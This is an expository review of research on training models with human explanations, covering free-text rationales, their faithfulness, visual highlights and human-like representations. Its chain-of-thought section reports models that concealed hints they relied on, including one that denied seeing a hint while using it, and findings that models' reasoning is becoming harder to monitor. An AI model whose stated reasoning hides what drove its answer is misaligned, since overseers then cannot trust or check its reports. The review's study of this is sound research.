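Free-text explanations could help a model more than highlights by adding facts it lacks, but many add none. Sun, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales*, sorted 1,221 explanations from CoS-E, the dataset of commonsense questions, by whether they add background knowledge and whether they leak the answer. An explanation leaks the answer if a reader can pick the right option from it without reasoning about the question.

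| | Leaks the answer | Doesn't leak the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Adds background knowledge | 6.7% | 4.8% |
| Adds none | 44.8% | 43.7% |

Over 88% of the explanations added no background knowledge. For a question about where to find a cheap book, the explanation was "discount shop retail shop", which gives away the option "discount store" without offering a reason. A better explanation, for why a basketball with a hole in it would not be full of air, supplies a fact that the reader still has to apply: "Air cannot stay in any object that has a hole in it."

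ECQA is a more carefully written set of explanations for the same questions, covering why each option is right or wrong. In a sample of 120 questions, crowd workers judged that 86% of its explanations added background knowledge, compared with 30% for CoS-E. But ECQA's explanations also leaked the answer more. People who saw the explanation and the options but not the question chose the right answer 78% of the time with ECQA and 43% with CoS-E.

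ECQA's explanations also leak the answer through their order, because they always discuss the correct option first. A model can learn to choose whichever option the explanation discusses first. Sun and colleagues trained the language model T5 with 5% of the ECQA explanations and gave it an explanation with each test question. It got 93.9% right with the original explanations and 76.7% when their sentences were shuffled.

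Their headline result is that training with 5% of the CoS-E explanations improved performance by 47.22%. This is a relative gain, from 40.7% to 59.9% accuracy, on the 59 questions whose explanations added knowledge without leaking the answer. Both models were given explanations during the test, but the lower-scoring one had never been given any in training, and the unfamiliar text seems to have lowered its accuracy. On the whole test set, its accuracy fell from 57.0% with the questions alone to 46.1% with explanations added.

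Training with explanations made the model less accurate when none were available at test time. Accuracy fell from 57.0% to 53.8% after training with 5% of the CoS-E explanations, and to 38.1% after training with all the ECQA explanations in random order. The model had learned to use explanations as inputs, which did not help it answer without them.

A third dataset, QuaRTz, gives better evidence that facts can help. Each of its questions comes with a general statement that doesn't reveal the answer, for example that a denser substance weighs more than the same volume of a less dense one. T5 got 70.9% right from the questions alone and 81.5% when it had the statements in both training and testing. This improvement requires somebody to supply the right statement for each new question.

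### Explanations written by a language model

Models can also write an explanation before they answer. In *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained LLaMA-2-7B to do this on 18 tasks and compared the result with training on labels alone. GPT-3.5, not people, wrote the training explanations, and the researchers kept only those that led to the right answer.

Zhu and colleagues found that explanations lowered accuracy on 11 of 18 tasks. Accuracy rose by more than 40 points on all four sets of maths problems, but fell by 9 points on a task about whether two questions mean the same thing. When they replaced the explanations with meaningless placeholders of equal length, the losses disappeared on the three tasks they tried, so the content of the explanations had caused the losses. They also examined 100 questions that only the model with explanations got wrong. In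 75 cases it had reasoned badly or missed the point, and in 23 it had only restated the question.

Zhu and colleagues also measured calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. A well-calibrated model is right about 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. They had the model answer each question ten times and used the share of answers that agreed as its confidence. They then sorted the answers into ten bands by confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy. The gap was smaller with explanations than with labels alone on 12 of the 18 tasks. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, it fell from 0.58 to 0.04.

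Calibration improved most where accuracy did, with a correlation of 0.97 between the two gains across tasks. This is partly expected, because a model that is confident but usually wrong becomes better calibrated if it starts getting the answers right. Both gains tended to be larger on harder tasks, where training on labels alone gave low accuracy. The maths results probably reflect the value of working step by step more than the value of human explanations, since someone who justifies an answer in one sentence doesn't usually write out the calculation.

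Explanations can also help models that don't write them out at test time. *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding* (2025) reports that training with explanations improved direct answers on tasks not in the training data more than training on labels alone did, especially for smaller models.

### What seems to matter

Explanations can improve a model's decisions only when the model can't learn everything it needs from the labels. Labels were not enough in the number task, where each rule had only ten examples, and MultiRC passages contain a lot of distracting text. An e-SNLI pair is only a couple of dozen words long, and the dataset has half a million labelled examples, so a model can learn most of what it needs from the labels alone.

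An explanation can improve a model's decisions only if it contains information that the model lacks and can apply to other examples, and most explanations in CoS-E don't. Highlights should include too much text rather than too little. Sufficiency seems to be a poor criterion for choosing among highlights, and agreement with human highlights is a poor predictor of whether the model's answers will improve.

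An explanation can help only if the model is able to use it. RoBERTa could not when it received only the two numbers to count. Stronger models may be better at using explanations, but they also need less help, as DeBERTa's small gain suggests. The differences among the four models Kamp and colleagues tested remain largely unexplained.

Even when explanations improve a model's decisions, annotators' time may be better spent labelling more examples. Metzner, Gao and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches in *Can human clinical rationales improve the performance and explainability of clinical text classification models?*, using cancer pathology reports from which a model had to identify the site of the original tumour. Adding 96,679 highlights made by specialists to the training data as short extra texts raised accuracy from 88.5% to 88.8%, while adding the same number of labelled reports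 raised it to 90.3%. A second, more accurate model went from 90.0% to 90.4% with highlights and 90.8% with reports. Metzner and colleagues recommend labelling more reports if accuracy is the goal. Highlights could still be the better choice where new reports are scarce, or where a specialist is already reading the report and can mark a phrase in a few seconds.

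## What do models learn by imitating people's written explanations?

Highlights identify the words to score during training, but free-text explanations do not, so researchers usually train the model to write similar explanations. Hase and Bansal observed that this seldom improves the model's answers. The model does learn to produce fluent reasons, though, and readers may easily mistake these for an account of how it decided.

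### Explaining after the answer or before it

Camburu and colleagues tried two designs on e-SNLI. In the first, the network predicts a label and then explains it. The network turns the premise and hypothesis into lists of numbers, and a classifier predicts the label from them. A decoder then writes the explanation from the same numbers, one word at a time. The decoder receives the label as its first word, using the correct label in training and the classifier's prediction in testing.

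In the second design, one network reads the pair and writes an explanation, and a separate network predicts the label from the explanation alone. Camburu and colleagues built this design with and without attention, which lets the first network draw on individual words in the pair as it writes. They graded the explanations for the first 100 test pairs by hand, giving partial credit for incomplete ones.

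| Design | Label accuracy | Correct explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 84.0% | none written |
| Predict, then explain | 84.0% | 34.7% |
| Explain, then predict | 81.6% | 49.8% |
| Explain, then predict, with attention | 81.7% | 64.3% |

Explaining first lowered accuracy by about two points but produced many more correct explanations. The networks differed in more than the order, because Camburu and colleagues chose the first network's settings by label accuracy alone and the other two networks' settings by how well they predicted human explanations. The 34.7% figure covers only the 80 pairs that the first network labelled correctly.

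They conclude that when the second design gets a label right, we can be more confident that it did so for the right reasons. This is partly true, because the label network sees only the explanation, but an explanation can lead to the right label without giving a good reason. In one test pair, three firefighters come out of a subway station, and the hypothesis is that they are putting out a fire inside it. The version without attention wrote that the firemen "are putting out of a subway station" and that this doesn't imply that they are putting out a fire. The explanation is garbled, but people typically use "doesn't imply" to explain a neutral pair, and the label network correctly answered "neutral".

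Human explanations in e-SNLI reveal their labels in the same way. Workers often wrote "X implies Y" for entailments and "one cannot X and Y simultaneously" for contradictions. The label network got 96.8% of the labels right from the human explanations alone, but it may have learned to recognise these phrases rather than follow the reasoning.

The network that writes the explanation also has to determine a label in some form before it can choose between "implies" and "doesn't imply", and the design doesn't show how it does this. The same hidden step is a problem in systems where a selector picks the words for a classifier.

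### The same target whatever happens inside

In both designs, the decoder learns by predicting a human explanation word by word. Its loss for one example is

$$-\sum_{t} \log p(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1}, x)$$

where the *w*s are the words that a person wrote and *x* is everything the decoder receives about the pair. If a human explanation has 12 words and the decoder gives each of them a probability of 50%, the loss is 12 × 0.69 = 8.3. The loss falls as the decoder makes the human sentence more probable.

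No part of this formula refers to how the network reached its label. Two networks could both answer "contradiction" for the racing dog, one by comparing "track" with "yard" and the other by ignoring the premise, having learned that hypotheses containing "yard" are usually contradictions. Training would still push both to produce the same sentence about people not having race tracks in their yards. The second network could accurately explain that the hypothesis contains "yard", but training would penalise that sentence because no annotator wrote it. So the loss rewards plausibility, and it rewards faithfulness only where the network happens to decide for the reason the person gave.

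This doesn't prove that the explanations are unfaithful. The label and the explanation may share most of their computation because that is easier to learn. But Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020), in *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, point out that a large network has enough parameters to learn both tasks well without sharing anything between them. They quote Narang and colleagues, who had warned that their own explanation-writing model might "just make up a reasonable-sounding explanation".

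Results from Camburu and colleagues show that a network can imitate human explanations closely without understanding them. Compared with two human explanations on BLEU, which measures word overlap, the predict-first network's explanations scored 22.4 and another person's scored 22.5. Yet only about a third of the network's explanations were correct.

Without further training, the network also got 57% of the labels right on MultiNLI, a set of sentence pairs from more varied sources. Guessing would get about a third right. But among the correctly labelled pairs that were checked, only 1.9% of the explanations were correct, which is about one explanation. Most were nonsense or off topic. The network's ability to label pairs carried over to the new texts much better than its ability to explain the labels. Writing a sentence about unfamiliar material is harder than choosing among three labels,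 so this isn't a clean test of whether the two abilities are connected. Still, a decoder that simply put the classifier's reasons into words should have done better.

An explanation that omits a detail doesn't show that the classifier overlooked it. In one pair, three hooded young men stand in a street facing the camera, and the hypothesis is that they are posing for a picture. The predict-first network wrongly answered "neutral" and explained that being in the middle of a street doesn't mean they are posing. Camburu and colleagues infer that the network chose "neutral" because it overlooked the camera. But the decoder had received the label "neutral" and had learned to justify whichever label it received, and a good justification of "neutral" would leave out the camera whether or not the classifier had overlooked it.

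### Explanations that contradict each other

A person who explains one answer by saying that snowboarding is done outside will not normally explain the next by saying that it isn't. Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues (2019), in *Make Up Your Mind! Adversarial Generation of Inconsistent Natural Language Explanations*, searched for such contradictions in the explain-first network with attention. Their method has four steps:

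1. Take an explanation that the network wrote, such as "Snowboarding is done outside", and turn it into contradictory statements by deleting "not" or by switching to the phrasing that goes with another label.
2. Give each contradictory statement, with the original premise, to a second network trained to work backwards from an explanation to a hypothesis.
3. Give the resulting hypothesis and the premise to the original network.
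4. Check whether its explanation is now exactly one of the contradictory statements.

One premise described a man snowboarding in midair, and the original hypothesis was that he is outside in the snow. The network labeled this "entailment" and generated the explanation that snowboarding is done outside. The search then produced the hypothesis "The guy is outside," which the network labeled "contradiction," with the explanation that snowboarding is not done outside.

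The search started from 9,824 test pairs and found 540 distinct pairs of contradictory explanations. In a sample of 100, 82 of the new hypotheses were realistic sentences, so about 443 of the contradictions probably came from realistic inputs, or about one for every 22 test pairs. Ordinary users would see them less often, since three attempts to find contradictions by hand failed. But the search counted only exact matches, so it missed any contradictions that were worded differently.

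Explanations can contradict each other and still be faithful. Suppose a system processes the same photograph twice and detects a dog only the first time. "There is a dog" and "there is no dog" would both be faithful, and the fault would lie in the system's vision. Camburu and colleagues conclude only that either an explanation is unfaithful or the decision process is faulty. For this network, a faulty decision process is more likely, because the label depends on the written explanation. The network had learned to write sentences about snowboarding in the right form without learning any stable fact about it.

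### Do the label and the explanation depend on the same things?

Wiegreffe and colleagues looked for a connection between label and explanation in T5, a language model with 220 million parameters. They trained it on e-SNLI and on two versions of CoS-E, the dataset of commonsense questions. They trained one T5 model to write the answer and then the explanation as a single text, and another to write explanations without seeing a label. They then used a separate network to predict the correct answer from each explanation. The table gives that network's accuracy in per cent.

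| Dataset | Human explanations | Explanations written with an answer | Explanations written without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 97.7 | 90.5 | 89.1 |
| CoS-E 1.0 | 84.8 | 62.0 | 53.5 |
| CoS-E 1.11 | 68.6 | 53.2 | 45.5 |

On commonsense questions, explaining first worked much worse than on e-SNLI. One reason is that even the human explanations there are incomplete without the question. For example, "usually a hamburger with friends indicates a good time" explains why people eating a hamburger with friends are trying to have fun, but a network given only this sentence and the answer options is missing the question. Adding the question raised accuracy with human explanations from 68.6% to 80.8% on the newer version of CoS-E, while adding the sentence pair on e-SNLI raised it by only a point. The e-SNLI workers were told to write explanations that make sense on their own, and the explain-first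 design depends on this unusual property of the dataset.

Wiegreffe and colleagues then ran two tests on the version that writes both the label and the explanation. In the first, they added random noise to the numbers that represent the input. If the label and the explanation come from connected processes, they should break down at about the same level of noise. On CoS-E 1.0, both held up to a noise variance of 15 and had collapsed at 20. For the hamburger question, the model still gave the right answer and a sensible reason at 15. At 20 it gave no valid answer, and its explanation was "a hamburger is a hamburger".

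In the second test, Wiegreffe and colleagues used gradients to find the words most important to the label, hid the top 10%, 20% or 30% of them, and retrained the model on the altered texts. This worsened the explanations more than hiding random words did. Hiding the words most important to the *explanation* also lowered label accuracy more than hiding random words did. Both effects appeared on all three datasets.

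T5 passed these tests, but Wiegreffe and colleagues describe them as necessary rather than sufficient conditions for faithfulness. A model that produces labels and explanations by separate routes could also pass. Labeling the racing dog pair correctly requires the words "track" and "yard", and so does writing a sensible sentence about it, so hiding those words would damage both outputs even if the two were unrelated. Enough noise will also break almost any process that reads the input. The tests do rule out a model whose explanations completely ignore the evidence behind its labels.

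### A test with images

In *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) changed the evidence that an explanation cites and checked whether the model's confidence fell. They trained four small models to judge whether an image makes a message persuasive. The models already used a shortcut. For the message "Make coffee at home", one called a picture of a kitchen persuasive because it contained a coffee machine, though people found it unpersuasive.

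People supplied the labels in this study by rating each image, but larger AI models wrote the explanations after being told the correct label. The results therefore concern imitation of written reasons in general rather than of human reasons. Lee and colleagues asked for several kinds of explanation, some covering only the evidence for the label and others weighing both sides, and collected about 5,700 for each small model.

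They measured three properties. An explanation is grounded if the image supports what it describes, and consistent if a reader could derive the model's answer from it. They tested the third property, sensitivity, by having GPT-5 write an instruction for weakening the evidence the explanation cited and an image editor carry it out. The model counted as sensitive if its confidence in its original answer then fell. For example, one trained model cited a colourful anatomical figure sitting on an exercise ball. When the editor replaced the figure with an ordinary person and kept the ball, the model's answer changed from "persuasive" to "unpersuasive". The table gives averages over the four models, in per cent.

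| Property | No further training | Rewarded for right answers only | Trained on explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groundedness | 61.5 | 67.6 | 79.3 |
| Consistency | 90.3 | 91.8 | 99.1 |
| Sensitivity | 75.1 | 59.2 | 65.7 |

After small models were trained on larger models' explanations, their own explanations described the image more accurately and were almost always consistent with their answers. But in three of the four models, the answers depended less often on the evidence that the explanations cited. In the fourth, Gemma, the share of answers that depended on the cited evidence rose from 63.4% to 69.3%. Lee and colleagues suggest that the drop occurred because the larger models' explanations mention minor details alongside important ones, and the small models learned to cite both.

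The fall in sensitivity is probably smaller than it looks. As a control, Lee and colleagues made random edits unrelated to the explanation, which lowered confidence in 53% of cases for the untrained models and 47% for those trained on explanations. So the untrained models reacted more to any edit. Removing the cited evidence lowered confidence more often than random edits did, by about 22 percentage points before training and 18 after it. The editing was also imperfect, since human judges found that only 75% of a sample of edits shifted persuasiveness in the intended direction. The safest reading is that training made the explanations look much better to a careful reader but did not strengthen their connection to the decision.

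A careful reader could not use the explanations to spot mistakes either. After training, 72% to 83% of the explanations for right answers were both grounded and consistent, depending on the model, compared with 74% to 81% of those for wrong answers.

### What people's reasons record

Even a model that imitated people perfectly would be imitating what they say about their decisions, which may not match how they made them. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in 1977 that people often have no direct access to the processes behind their own judgments. In one of their experiments, passers-by in a shop chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings and strongly favoured the pair on the far right. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when asked, nearly everyone denied that it had influenced their choice.

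In experiments on "choice blindness", Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and their colleagues showed people two photographs of faces and asked which was more attractive. They then handed over the chosen photograph, or sometimes secretly the other one, and asked people to explain their choice. Many people didn't notice the swap and explained a choice they had not made, sometimes by mentioning a feature that only the face they had rejected had.

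K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued that verbal reports can still be good evidence when people say aloud what they are thinking while they work on a task. Reports are less reliable when people explain afterwards why they did something, because they may work out a likely reason rather than remember the actual one.

By that standard, e-SNLI explanations are poor records of reasoning. Workers wrote them to explain labels that other people had already chosen. The instructions encouraged them to focus on what was not obvious and skip anything the premise and hypothesis had in common. Camburu and colleagues preferred "Anyone can knit, not just women" to "It cannot be inferred they are women", because the first makes sense by itself. These rules are reasonable for collecting good arguments, but a person comparing two sentences presumably notices what they share, and the explanations leave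 that out.

A model can therefore match human explanations without matching human reasoning. Its text may not reflect how it decided, and the human text it learned from may not reflect how people decide. Wang (2026) makes a similar argument in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* about language models that predict people's choices and supply reasons for them. A person who turns down a gamble may dislike losses, may have paid attention only to the worst outcome, or may be following a simple rule. A system that predicts the refusal and then writes a convincing paragraph about fear of loss has not shown which of these was the cause. The same evidence would fit a system that predicts choices well and separately writes plausible explanations for them.

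Wang proposes that researchers first state which part of a decision they claim to explain, then collect evidence suited to that part. Records of where people look can help test claims about attention, and changing how a gamble describes its gains and losses can help test claims about fear of loss. The same approach would suit claims that a model reasons as people do. If fear of loss drives both people's choices and the model's, rewording the gamble should change both in the same way. Researchers would need to test this, because similar explanations don't show that the model's choices would change.

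### Intentions and standards

People also read more into an explanation than it contains. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) draws on social science research that divides explanations of behaviour into a chain of causes and an intention ("she drank the water because she was thirsty"). People readily supply intentions, and in a classic experiment they attributed feelings and goals to moving shapes. When a translation system always makes doctors male, a user may conclude that it "believes" all doctors are men.

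Jacovi and Goldberg's main example is a film review: "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." Suppose a selector trained on human highlights picks words from the review, and a classifier sees only those words. Suppose also that "Iran" usually appears in negative reviews in the training data, and that replacing it with "Hawaii" would make the answer positive. Annotators would avoid marking "Iran" as a reason to dislike a film, so the selector has learned not to mark it. The selector settles on "negative" because of "Iran" but passes "disappointed" to the classifier. A user would think the system had made an innocent mistake about that word.

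The example is invented, but Jacovi and Goldberg also tested whether real systems of this kind pass on information in ways that users wouldn't expect. They trained a network to predict each system's answer from only the positions of the selected words. For one system that classified film reviews, the network was right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The positions therefore revealed something about a decision that the selector had supposedly not made yet, though this doesn't prove that the classifier used them.

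They conclude that developers should not aim for plausibility. Users want to understand the decision, but training for plausibility rewards persuasive explanations, and these aims conflict when the answer is wrong. They prefer a system that first decides from the full text, then finds words that lead to the same decision on their own, and presents them as supporting evidence found afterwards. Users would then understand what the marked words are, though the words might still leave out some of what influenced the decision.

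A good reply to this argument is that people hold decisions to the stated reasons, whatever went on in the decision-maker's head. A court reviewing a ruling examines the judge's written reasons and can overturn the ruling if they are bad, but it doesn't need to know whether the judge first had a hunch. On this view, human explanations are valuable because they express the standards a decision should meet, and a model that learns to state those standards gives people something to check. Jacovi and Goldberg themselves list disputing a decision as a use for explanations. A user might object that the model ignored an important passage, or that the passage it marked should have led to a different outcome.

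The reply works well for a single decision. Anyone who reads the film review can see that "disappointed that it's so short" is weak evidence of a bad film, and can overturn the answer without knowing that the word "Iran" affected it. The reply works less well for later decisions, because the system would go on marking down films about Iran while users who argued about "disappointed" corrected the wrong fault.

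Reasons can serve as standards only if they also bind the decision-maker in similar cases. A judge who gives a principle in one ruling has to follow it in the next or explain the difference. Imitation doesn't teach this consistency, because the loss compares each explanation with a human sentence, not with the model's other answers. The network that said snowboarding is done outside, and also that it isn't, had scored well in training for each sentence. GPT-5.2 was also inconsistent when it let a car kill four men, citing a principle of not intervening, but intervened when the four were women. Some researchers now train models directly on whether their explanations match their behaviour.

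### Chains of thought

Large language models learn to write explanations largely from human text. Writing a chain of thought before answering resembles the explain-first design used on e-SNLI, in which the label network saw only the explanation. But a language model can still see the question when it answers, so its answer doesn't have to depend on the chain of thought.

In an early test by Miles Turpin and colleagues in 2023, hints significantly changed models' answers, but the models' chains of thought did not mention the hints, according to *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026). Anthropic reported in 2025 that reasoning models, which developers train to work through problems at length before answering, often fail to mention such hints too. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* also describes cases in which a reasoning model wrote that it saw no hints in the question but used one anyway.

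The passers-by who denied that position had affected their choice did much the same, but the causes may differ. A model trained on millions of human justifications could easily have learned the habit from them. People seldom write "I chose B because someone told me to" when they justify an answer to an exam question, so a model that imitates them would seldom write it either.

Newer models also need the text less. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests leading models before release, reported on this in December 2026. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than AISI had expected.

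One of the tests used maths problems that models had to solve without writing down any working. *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes. The previous best model tested solved problems that would take such a student about six minutes.

This result changes what we can infer from a model's written working, though it doesn't show that the working is false. If a model can't solve a problem without writing out the steps, at least some of the steps must contribute to the answer. If it can solve the problem without writing them, it may reach the answer first and then write the kind of solution a person would write, as the e-SNLI workers did when they explained labels they had been given.

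The trend will probably continue, because better imitation of human text tends to produce models that depend less on the reasoning they write down. In OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Wang, Low and colleagues report that models reason better without a chain of thought when the base model, the version before any further training, predicts text better. Some changes to the network's design have the same effect. They also found that models can become better at controlling what their chain of thought contains through reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs, or through training on text that other models wrote.

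## Do explanations make a model's internal representations more human-like?

A model can learn to write like people without representing problems the way people do. Its representations are harder to check than its sentences because researchers can't directly compare the thousands of numbers inside a network with a person's thoughts. Instead, they compare which things people and networks treat as similar, look for particular information inside the network, or compare the mistakes people and networks make.

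There is little direct evidence. Two teams have examined networks trained on image regions that people marked. One used brain recordings and the other used people's judgements, and they got opposite results. For explanations in words, the closest experiments measured behaviour or accuracy rather than representations, and some used text generated from templates.

### Which things are alike

Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and colleagues proposed representational similarity analysis in 2008 to relate brain activity, behaviour and models, as *Higher-order Comparisons of Sentence Encoder Representations* (2019) recounts. The method takes a set of items and records how alike each pair is. People can rate the pairs, and for a network researchers calculate how close its two lists of numbers are. Then they check whether the people and the network find the same pairs alike. Suppose the items are pictures of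 a dog, a lizard and a fern:

| Pair | Similarity for people | Rank | Similarity in the network | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog and lizard | 0.5 | 1 | 0.3 | 2 |
| Lizard and fern | 0.2 | 2 | 0.7 | 1 |
| Dog and fern | 0.1 | 3 | 0.2 | 3 |

The network puts the lizard closest to the fern, perhaps because both pictures are green. A common measure of agreement is Spearman's rank correlation:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 2}{3 \times 8} = 0.5$$

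Here *n* is the number of pairs and *d* is the difference between a pair's two ranks. The result is 1 if the two rankings are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

A high score doesn't show that the network uses its representations as people do. The network might put the dog near the lizard only because both have eyes. One of its layers might also arrange the pictures as people would, while the network still bases its label on the background. Training on highlights can have this kind of shallow effect. In one case, attention training changed only a network's top layer.

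A low similarity score can also mislead. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026), in *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses*, show that representations which serve a network equally well can have different patterns of similarity, and that ordinary training can make the pattern drift. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), two networks that both computed whether a sum was odd or even scored as less similar to each other than to a network that computed only simple features. Scores also need a baseline, because in *What shapes feature representations?* (2020), networks trained on one task resembled untrained networks more than they resembled networks trained on a different task.

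Even the human side of the comparison is open to dispute. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) mentions the psychologist Amos Tversky's 1977 argument that people's similarity judgements break the rules that distances obey. For instance, people may judge an unfamiliar thing to be more like a familiar one than the other way round, whereas the distance between two points is the same in both directions.

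### Probes and shared mistakes

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read one piece of information from a network's internal representation. For the racing dog example, a probe might take the 4,096 numbers that represent each sentence and predict whether the two sentences describe different places. If it succeeds on new pairs, the representations contain that information. But the network may still answer "contradiction" because the hypothesis contains "yard", without using the information about places. Ananthula and Kumarappan (2026), in *Decodable but Not Faithful*, add that a powerful probe may learn the task itself instead of finding the answer in the representation. Researchers therefore run controls, such as training the same probe on random labels.

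Shared mistakes are informative because any two good classifiers will agree on easy cases. If people and a network both mistake a blurred cat for a fox, they may be using similar cues. *HumanDec* (2026) compared models fine-tuned on correct labels with models fine-tuned on the answers people gave. The models trained on correct labels generally predicted the whole range of human answers better, but those trained on human answers more often predicted exactly which wrong category a person would choose. Such a match can arise without human-like vision. One model still predicted people's choices better than a comparison model after the researchers removed the visual content, so part of its advantage came from which answers it tended to give.

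### Image regions that people marked

The best-developed work on representations uses a visual equivalent of highlights. In *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022) used data from ClickMe, a game in which a player uncovers the parts of a picture that should help a partner recognise the object. The game produced maps of these parts for 196,499 images. The partner was a neural network, so the maps record what people thought would help a network, which may differ slightly from what people use themselves.

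Fel and colleagues added an explanation loss that compares these maps with the network's input gradients at several levels of blur. They first rescaled both so that the loss compares only their patterns, which keeps the small gradients of confident networks from distorting the comparison.

Fel and colleagues scored each network by correlating its maps with human maps and dividing by the agreement between groups of people (0.66). The highest score among 84 existing networks was 38%. Training one transformer to match the human maps raised its score from 28.7% to 72.6% and its accuracy by 4%. But the score is based on the same gradients that the training loss targeted, so the increase is weak evidence of a wider change in the model's representations.

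A second experiment tested something the loss didn't target. Fel and colleagues had 199 people decide within 550 milliseconds whether a picture contained an animal, with between 1% and 100% of its important pixels visible. As more pixels appeared, the specially trained transformer's accuracy rose much as people's did, while the ordinary transformer needed more of the picture. However, the important pixels came from a similar marking game, and a network trained to use such regions should need fewer of them. The experiment also measured decisions rather than internal representations.

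In *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models*, Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues (2023) trained six networks in the same way. They then tested how well the networks' internal representations predicted the activity of neurons in an object-recognition area of two monkeys' brains. The six did significantly better than the best of 135 other networks at all three recording sites. This seems to be the closest anyone has come to showing that human explanations make internal representations more like those of a brain.

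The recordings came from monkeys, though, and each monkey saw only 14 images. The recordings also came from brain areas that respond strongly to faces, and ClickMe players tended to mark animals' faces, so some of the improvement may reflect a shared preference for faces.

Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating alignment between humans and neural network representations in image-based learning tasks*, tested how well the networks of Fel and colleagues predict human learning. In one task, 91 people saw 120 pictures and had to work out which of two dinosaurs would like each one as a gift. The hidden rule depended on how metallic, food-related or animal-related the picture was. In another task, 82 people chose between pictures that earned different rewards. Demircan and colleagues trained a simple model on each network's representations of the pictures, in the order each person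 saw them, and checked how well it predicted that person's next choice.

Training on marked regions improved accuracy on these tasks on average, but it didn't consistently make the networks better at predicting people's choices. The representations also became less similar to the features that defined the tasks, which other researchers had derived from people's similarity judgements. Networks that matched the ClickMe maps more closely tended to match people's choices less well (a correlation of −0.48). Demircan and colleagues suggest that matching people on which pixels matter may conflict with matching them on what whole images mean.

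### Captions and descriptions

The networks that best predicted people's choices in those experiments had learned to match photographs with captions. These networks had also seen far more images than most of the others, so Demircan and colleagues compared networks of equal size that other researchers had trained on the same 15 million images. Those trained with captions always predicted people's choices better than those trained on the images alone. Captions written by people may therefore make representations more human-like, although they also give a network more information than the images alone. Captions also differ from explanations in that they don't give reasons for an answer.

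Mu, Liang and Goodman (2019), in *Shaping Visual Representations with Language for Few-Shot Classification*, trained networks to recognise a new category from one or a few pictures. Each network averages its representations of the example pictures and compares new pictures with that average. During training, a second network was trained to generate descriptions of the category from the average. Mu and colleagues discarded the second network before testing, so the language could help only by changing how the first network represented pictures.

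Training with crowd workers' detailed descriptions of bird photographs, 20 per species, raised accuracy on unfamiliar species from 58.0% to 61.2%. On artificial scenes of coloured shapes, software-generated descriptions raised accuracy from 60.6% to 67.3%. Descriptions containing only the colour words, or everything except them, helped less than the full descriptions. Language therefore changed the representations in a useful way, but Mu and colleagues didn't compare those representations with people's. The bird network may have learned to encode the shape of a beak without grouping birds as people do.

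Kumar, Correa and colleagues (2022) compared networks with people, but only in their behaviour, in *Using natural language and program abstractions to instill human inductive biases*. An inductive bias is a learner's expectation about what a new problem will be like. To capture people's expectations, the researchers showed them four-by-four boards of red and white squares with one square covered. Each person guessed the covered square's colour, assuming a very simple rule had produced the board, and passed the result to the next person. Over many rounds the boards drifted towards patterns people find natural, such as lines and letters. A neural network then generated control boards with similar statistics but without the human guesses.

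In the main task, a player uncovers squares one at a time and tries to find all the red ones while uncovering few white ones. People did better on the human boards. A network trained only on human boards nevertheless did better on the machine-made ones, which suggests that it had learned the statistics rather than the shapes. Kumar and colleagues then gave it a second task during training, which was to predict a numerical summary of the hidden board:

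| What the network also learned to predict | Boards on which it then did better |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Machine-made |
| The board itself, square by square | No clear difference |
| Template text listing the row and column of each red square | Machine-made |
| Descriptions written by people | Human |
| Short drawing programs built from basic commands | No clear difference |
| Drawing programs that reuse learned shortcuts | Human |

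People's descriptions gave the network the human pattern, and it became *worse* than the ordinary network on the machine-made boards. This makes a general improvement in learning an unlikely explanation. But drawing programs had the same effect when the software could store a frequent shape as a shortcut. Kumar and colleagues conclude that what matters is abstraction. People wrote "U shape", the software had found the same shape for itself, and a list of coordinates contains no such concept. (The lists may also have suffered because the language model that summarised them had learned from ordinary sentences.)

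This is probably the best experiment on whether human language makes a network think more like people, but it doesn't settle whether explanations make a network's representations more human-like. The descriptions cover what a board looks like rather than why an answer is right. Kumar and colleagues also inferred a change in representation from a change in behaviour. Their only similarity analysis covered the summaries of the descriptions and programs for three boards, not the trained network's own representations.

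### Explanations from templates

In *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure*, Lampinen, Roy and colleagues (2021) used explanations of answers, but software filled them in from templates. Their networks controlled an agent that had to pick the odd one out of several objects. In one experiment, the correct object in training had a unique colour, shape and texture, so any of the three would identify it. The agent also learned to predict an explanation that mentioned only one of them, for example that its choice was right because the object was uniquely square. In the test, one object had a unique colour, another had a unique shape and a third had a unique texture.

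Agents trained without explanations mostly chose by colour, the easiest feature. Agents trained to explain by shape, colour or texture chose by that feature in more than 85% of cases. The reward had never favoured one feature over another, so the explanations must have caused the difference.

The agents seem to have used what they learned for the explanations when they made their choices, although a network could in principle have learned to name the shape and still have chosen by colour. They learned to predict the explanations much sooner than they learned the tasks, which fits this account. Explanations about randomly chosen, irrelevant objects had no benefit, and giving agents the explanations to read didn't help either.

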